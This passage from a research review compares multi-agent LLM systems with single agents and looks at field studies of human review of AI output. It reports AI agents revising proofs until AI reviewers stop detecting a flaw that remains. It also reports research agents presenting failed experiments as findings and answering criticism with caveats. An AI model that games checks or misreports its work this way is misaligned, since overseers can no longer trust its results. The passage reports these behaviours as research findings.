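Debate clearly helped only when all three samples differed, leaving the vote without a majority. But in 31 of the 47 cases where debate helped, at least two samples had agreed on a wrong answer, and the vote would not have revealed the problem. (Hu and colleagues attribute these 31 cases, or 66%, to unanimous votes, but by their own counts only 17 of the 47 were unanimous.) Debating only when there was no majority raised the score to 45.0%, but the improvement over always debating could be due to chance. A second model showed the same pattern more weakly.

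### A result in favour of multi-agent systems

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version of the model used in *PACE*, on 1,000 questions of the same kind. Besides debate, they tested a mixture of agents, in which several copies of the model write answers and a second layer of copies reads them all and writes improved ones. After one or more such layers, a final copy merges the results.

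| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% |

At comparable computing budgets, debate was therefore 1.3 points better than voting, and the mixture was 2.7 points better. Voting stopped improving at about ten samples, while the mixture kept improving up to the largest budget, about 20 times the computing needed for one answer. Agents plausibly gain this advantage by reading one another's work. More votes can't change the most common answer once it is settled, but a model that reads several attempts may find a better answer than any of them.

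The studies measured different things, which makes their results hard to compare:

| Study | Models | What was equal | Multi-agent result minus single-agent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 14 combinations of model and benchmark | agents and samples | −3.1 points |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 open models | number of answers written | −0.4 |
| Tran and Kiela | several | thinking tokens | −0.7 |
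| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Llama 3.1 8B | total tokens | −1.5 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | estimated running time | +1.3 (debate), +2.7 (mixture) |

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted computation. By Wunderlich and colleagues' formulas, their hardware takes about 12 times as long to write a token as to read one. The debate in the earlier example, which used as many total tokens as 16 samples, would take only about as long to run as 10. Counting running time therefore makes debate look better than it does in *PACE*. But it can't explain the disagreement with Ferreira and colleagues, because they ignored the computation used for reading and still found a tie.

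Model size may also matter, because a larger model is probably better at telling a good argument from a bad one when it reads other agents' answers. When *PACE* tested a two-layer mixture of agents with the 8B model, the mixture was 7.2 points worse than voting. But when Wunderlich and colleagues repeated their tests with the 8B model, two of the three mixtures with one more model than layers were still the most accurate configurations for the computation they used. Size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Neither of the models Wunderlich and colleagues tested was trained to reason at length before answering, so the results may differ for models that are.

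Chance could also account for some of the advantage. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, and Wunderlich and colleagues chose each method's best configuration and compared the methods on the same questions. Debate and the mixture had more chances to score well by luck, because they have two settings to vary and voting has only one. However, the mixture also did well on a second benchmark, and neighbouring configurations gave similar results, so the advantage is less likely to be luck alone. Still, 2.7 points is a small gain, and the choice of model made a much larger difference. No method with the 8B model reached 53%, while the 70B model scored 64.3% with a single answer.

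### Tasks that agents can divide

The tests so far gave every agent the same short question. Practical agents search the web, edit files and carry out tasks of many steps, where a team can share the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on such tasks:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and the system combines their outputs without checking them or voting.
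- Centralised: a coordinating agent divides the work and reviews the results.
- Decentralised: the agents exchange messages and try to reach agreement, as in a debate.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the work, and the agents can also message one another.

The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions. Combining the models and arrangements with six sets of tasks gave 260 configurations in the latest version of the study.

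| Task | Single agent's success | Best team's success | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
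| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams of agents performed almost the same as a single agent (−0.3%). The difference depended most on whether the task could be split. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these one after the other and covered less.

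Crafting an object in Minecraft involves looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and then making the object, and each step depends on the one before. The teams invented subtasks anyway. One agent researched the recipe, and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages used up much of the budget.

The kind of team also affected how errors spread. Kim and colleagues used records of what the agents did to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. With the single agent set at 1, the estimate was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. This fits the idea that a coordinator catches mistakes before they reach the final result.

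Independent teams had an average success rate of 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for single agents, so they failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. The estimate of error spread didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66).

A better predictor was how well the single agent did alone. Teams tended to help when the single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time and to do harm above that, as the earlier formula for correcting and spoiling answers would predict. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of configurations on software repair and command-line tasks. The paper calls the threshold a practical rule, not a universal principle, and the table includes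 an exception. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent at office tasks even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time.

Under this rule, a team of agents that helps with today's model may become a hindrance when a better model replaces it, much as human help in chess lost its value when engines improved. The threshold itself is less certain, partly because the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each configuration. The full statistical model, which includes many features besides the threshold, explains only 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it.

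The comparison was also not fully matched, because Kim and colleagues gave the single agent and the teams the same maximum number of steps, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Several agents also make more attempts than one. In financial analysis, the independent team improved on the single agent by 57% although its agents never communicated, so most of the best team's 81% gain was possible without coordination. The losses on planning are therefore more convincing than the size of the gain in finance, since the planning teams did worse despite using more tokens.

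Two smaller results also favor a single agent. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best coding agents lose nearly half of their capability when two of them share the work. Dividing a problem by role doesn't help if every decision needs all of the information. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes a simulation of Mars rover decisions in which separate agents handled telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. They had no measurable advantage over one agent that received the complete scenario, and they were slower.

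### Essays, reports and designs

A majority vote doesn't work for essays because no two drafts are identical. The system has to pick one draft, merge several or let one agent write the final text. A fair single-agent baseline can't rely on voting either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing the team with a single model that writes several drafts independently, then reads them all once to select or combine them. With the token counts used earlier, nine drafts and a final merging step would use 7,700 tokens, slightly fewer than the three-agent debate.

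Researchers have rarely made this comparison. The closest is a test by Ferreira and colleagues, in which models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists. Three AI models that hadn't taken part compared every claim with a reference article. Of the claims that they could check, this share was correct:

| Method | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| One agent | 54.6% |
| Debate | 55.6% |
| Nine independent samples | 64.6% |
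| Debate with different personas | 51.8% |

Debate was barely better than one agent and 9 points worse than independent samples. It is less clear why the samples did so well. They couldn't have gained from a vote on the final text, and nine biographies judged separately should on average be about as accurate as one. The measure covers only accuracy, so a short, dull biography with few errors would score higher than a rich one with several. No person judged whether the texts were well organised or worth reading.

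The large gain in financial analysis is more encouraging for using a team of agents to write reports, since collecting material from several sources is a large part of that work. But the scores in that experiment measured only whether the facts were right, not the quality of the writing or the argument. The coaches who preferred DeepDebater's arguments did judge quality, but they compared them with arguments written by people, not by a single agent.

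Combining drafts doesn't seem to require different models. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which merging repeated outputs from one strong model could do better than merging outputs from several models. This agrees with Ferreira and colleagues' finding that the ability of a team's members matters more than their variety.

In Qian's own experiment, groups of two or three recent models discussed 50 political and social questions that had no right answer, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet by their last turn, they still held their original answer in 92% to 97% of cases, whichever models took part.

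Qian didn't score the quality of the answers, and keeping an opinion isn't in itself a mistake. The agents may also have improved their reasons without changing their conclusions. But the instructions largely determined how much the agents appeared to disagree, so a transcript full of criticism is weak evidence that the criticism improved the final text.

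## Human-in-the-loop and multi-agent pipelines in practice

Most of the experiments so far used short tasks. Field studies follow people and AI systems through real work, such as designing a product or maintaining a company's software for two years, and can reveal drawbacks that a short test would miss. But they rarely measure what the AI would have produced alone, and often no independent evaluator scores the results. Most of them can therefore show at best augmentation, meaning that people with AI outperform people alone.

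### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In 2024, each employee spent a day on a real problem from their business unit, such as developing an idea for a new product or package. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair (one technical and one commercial specialist), and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Experts scored the proposals without knowing which condition they came from.

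| Condition | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

For people working alone, this is clear augmentation. For pairs, the gain from AI was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI were the most likely to write a proposal in the top 10%, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe as synergy between teamwork and AI. But the pairs' lead over individuals with AI falls just short of significance (p = 0.06), and it isn't synergy in the sense of beating the AI alone.

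The researchers didn't test GPT-4 alone on the same problems, though they could have. It might have done nearly as well, because many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. But some of them may have contributed a lot through their instructions to the AI, which the sentence count doesn't measure.

The experiment gives a clue about what people contribute. Everyone produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. AI improved the average idea, but participants who used it picked their best idea only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% expected by chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that people may judge ideas less critically when an AI helped produce them.

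Four of the study's authors worked at the company, which had also paid another author as a consultant and made gifts to the Harvard institute behind the study. The blind scoring and preregistered plan limit how much these ties could have affected the results.

### An AI tool in a dispute between scientists

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design an experiment together to settle the question. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes one from 2026 in which language models did part of the preparation. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it more when the group is also a minority in their own community.

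The models extracted each side's claims, organised them and suggested first designs for experiments, which the researchers then refined. The two resulting experiments showed that people did overestimate more in that case, and the two sides' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

Here the AI helped the scientists state what they disagreed about, and the data settled the question, so nobody had to trust an AI's verdict or decide which side argued better. But Mellers and colleagues didn't compare the process with an adversarial collaboration without AI, so the case shows that this division of work is feasible, but not whether it is faster or produces better experiments.

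### Two companies' views of multi-agent design

In June 2025, Anthropic described its multi-agent research system, in which a lead agent divides a question and several subagents search for information at the same time. On the company's internal evaluation, the system did 90.2% better than a single agent. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so extra computation may explain much of the gain.

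In the same month, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against multi-agent designs. In its example, two subagents build parts of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One produces a background in the style of a different game, and the other produces a bird that doesn't match it. Neither can see the other's choices. Cognition therefore recommended a single agent that keeps the whole history of the work, though it gave examples and no measurements.

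The two companies disagreed less than this suggests, since Anthropic also said that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel. Both positions fit the finding that teams of agents help mainly when a task can be split.

### Google's AI co-mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that Google built for mathematicians. A coordinating agent first agrees on goals with the user. It then assigns each goal to another agent, which can call on further agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. A report counts as finished only when every AI reviewer has approved it.

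The research organisation Epoch AI tested the system on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), then a record, while the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from coordination, because the system also had up to 48 hours per problem, its own tools and no token limit. Evaluations of single models normally limit tokens.

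The system's developers think its main use is in working with a mathematician, and one case comes close to showing synergy. Marc Lackenby gave the system an open question about finite groups, and it tried to prove and disprove the statement at the same time. While reviewing one attempt, an AI reviewer noticed a way to prove the statement, and the system wrote up a proof. A reviewer then found a gap in it. Lackenby read the flawed proof, thought its strategy was clever and saw how to fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete version.

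In this attempt, the AI had failed without Lackenby's help. But nobody reran the system to see whether it could have filled the gap itself, and nobody knows whether Lackenby would have found a proof without it. The developers also chose to report this success, and they say other users found the system less effective.

The reviewing agents didn't always help. Zheng and colleagues report that an agent that can't repair a flaw sometimes keeps revising until the reviewers no longer detect it. They say this is rare, but the resulting argument is still wrong and harder for a person to check. In other cases the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round of revision. Users learned to recognise these loops and trust the output less.

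### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished AI research papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given inputs unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 could delegate work to subagents. It had six days for each question and $3,000 to spend on its own model use, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

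They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, though most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had thought agents couldn't do this. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. They tried promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were weak, and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

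Criticism didn't solve this problem. The agents had AI reviewers, and one of these never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, but it listed the serious ones alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Finding a fault therefore wasn't enough, because the agents didn't go back and change the research. (Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.)

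The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample. A further run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

The experiment did not test researchers working with the agents throughout. A researcher who told the agent on the first day that its data were too limited might have changed the outcome with little effort, much as Lackenby did by filling one gap.

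### How multi-agent systems fail

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues classified failures in seven multi-agent systems by reading records of what the agents did. They found 14 types, in three groups that *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises:

- System design: agents violate their task or role, or have no clear rule for when to stop. Poorly chosen roles cause similar trouble, as when the Minecraft teams gave agents subtasks that nobody needed.
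- Misalignment between agents: information gets lost, or agents ignore one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised each other's estimates and a correct minority view disappeared.
- Verification: nobody checks the work properly. In another case from the same study, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

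*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the groups accounted for about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures in an early version of the collection, which had just over 200 records. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection has since grown to 1,642 records, which a language model labelled. The percentages in the latest revision differ from earlier ones, according to *Maat* (2026), so the early figures are only a rough guide.

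Newer counts each cover a single system. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same failure types to its own agents' records. The most common specific problem it lists is repeating steps (15.7%), while withholding information (0.8%) and ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) are rare. Data from one system can't show whether failures have become rarer in general.

The list of failure types is also incomplete for agents that belong to different people and keep their information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that don't arise in a shared workspace, such as nobody discovering that another agent has a capability the team needs.

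*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone won't remove these failures, since even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. The problems in Google's review loops support this. But some of the failures aren't specific to teams. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested exceeded a nine-page limit they had been told about, a mistake a single agent could also make. To show that coordination caused the failures in multi-agent systems, researchers would also need to count the failures of single agents on the same tasks.

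Adding agents doesn't make up for a bad structure either. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising with team size. A team of eight isn't necessarily the best, because token counts don't measure the quality of the software.

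### Reasons to keep a person

A company may want a person in a pipeline even if the person doesn't improve the measured quality of the output.

One reason is that when an automated system causes harm, someone has to answer for it and have the authority to stop or change the system. *The Ineliminable Anchor* similarly argues that in systems with many parts, each part may work as designed while their interaction causes an accident, so information about the consequences has to reach someone who can act on it.

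Approval differs from checking for errors because it can concern what people want. In Google's system, the mathematician approves the research question and goals before work starts. A model could correctly prove a statement that nobody cares about, and measuring its error rate would not reveal the problem.

People may also need to understand the result. Lackenby saw little point in having the system solve a problem he knew nothing about. In software, reviewing a colleague's code spreads knowledge of how the program works, which a team needs when something breaks. Both sides in the dispute about minority faces had helped design the experiments, which probably made the results easier for them to accept.

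None of these reasons apply if the person is in the loop only ceremonially, without time to look at the work.

### Whether reviewers can keep pace

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that others can review before someone merges it. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's labels.

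| | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer therefore roughly doubled, though some of the increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and estimated a gain of about 46%. Two stricter methods gave about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

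The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But this is weak evidence that quality held up, because the measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. Nobody scored the software independently, and the study had no AI-alone arm.

The clearest problem was in review. Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The percentages in the table understate the change. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, so each reviewer commented on about as many as before.

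The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment. This suggests that people gave each change less attention, although some may have read the code and approved it without commenting.

This evidence comes from one company with an unusually strong push to use AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code projects at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect differences between contributors more than the effect of AI. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before tools for such automation were in use, to below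 30%, or to about 40% in projects active throughout the period.

Studies of open-source software differ on how much attention AI-written code gets. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that a person made with AI were closed without an explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from people, and pull requests from all five were merged faster. Comments are an imperfect measure of human attention because automated reviewers write them too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments.

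Mathematicians face the same problem. Zheng and colleagues note that an AI system can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to check it. Adding AI reviewers saves time but removes the reasons for having a person in the review.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and that they monitor the code people no longer read. The fact-checking experiment suggests sending people the cases where the AI is least sure, but a company would first have to test whether its reviewers do better than the AI on those cases.
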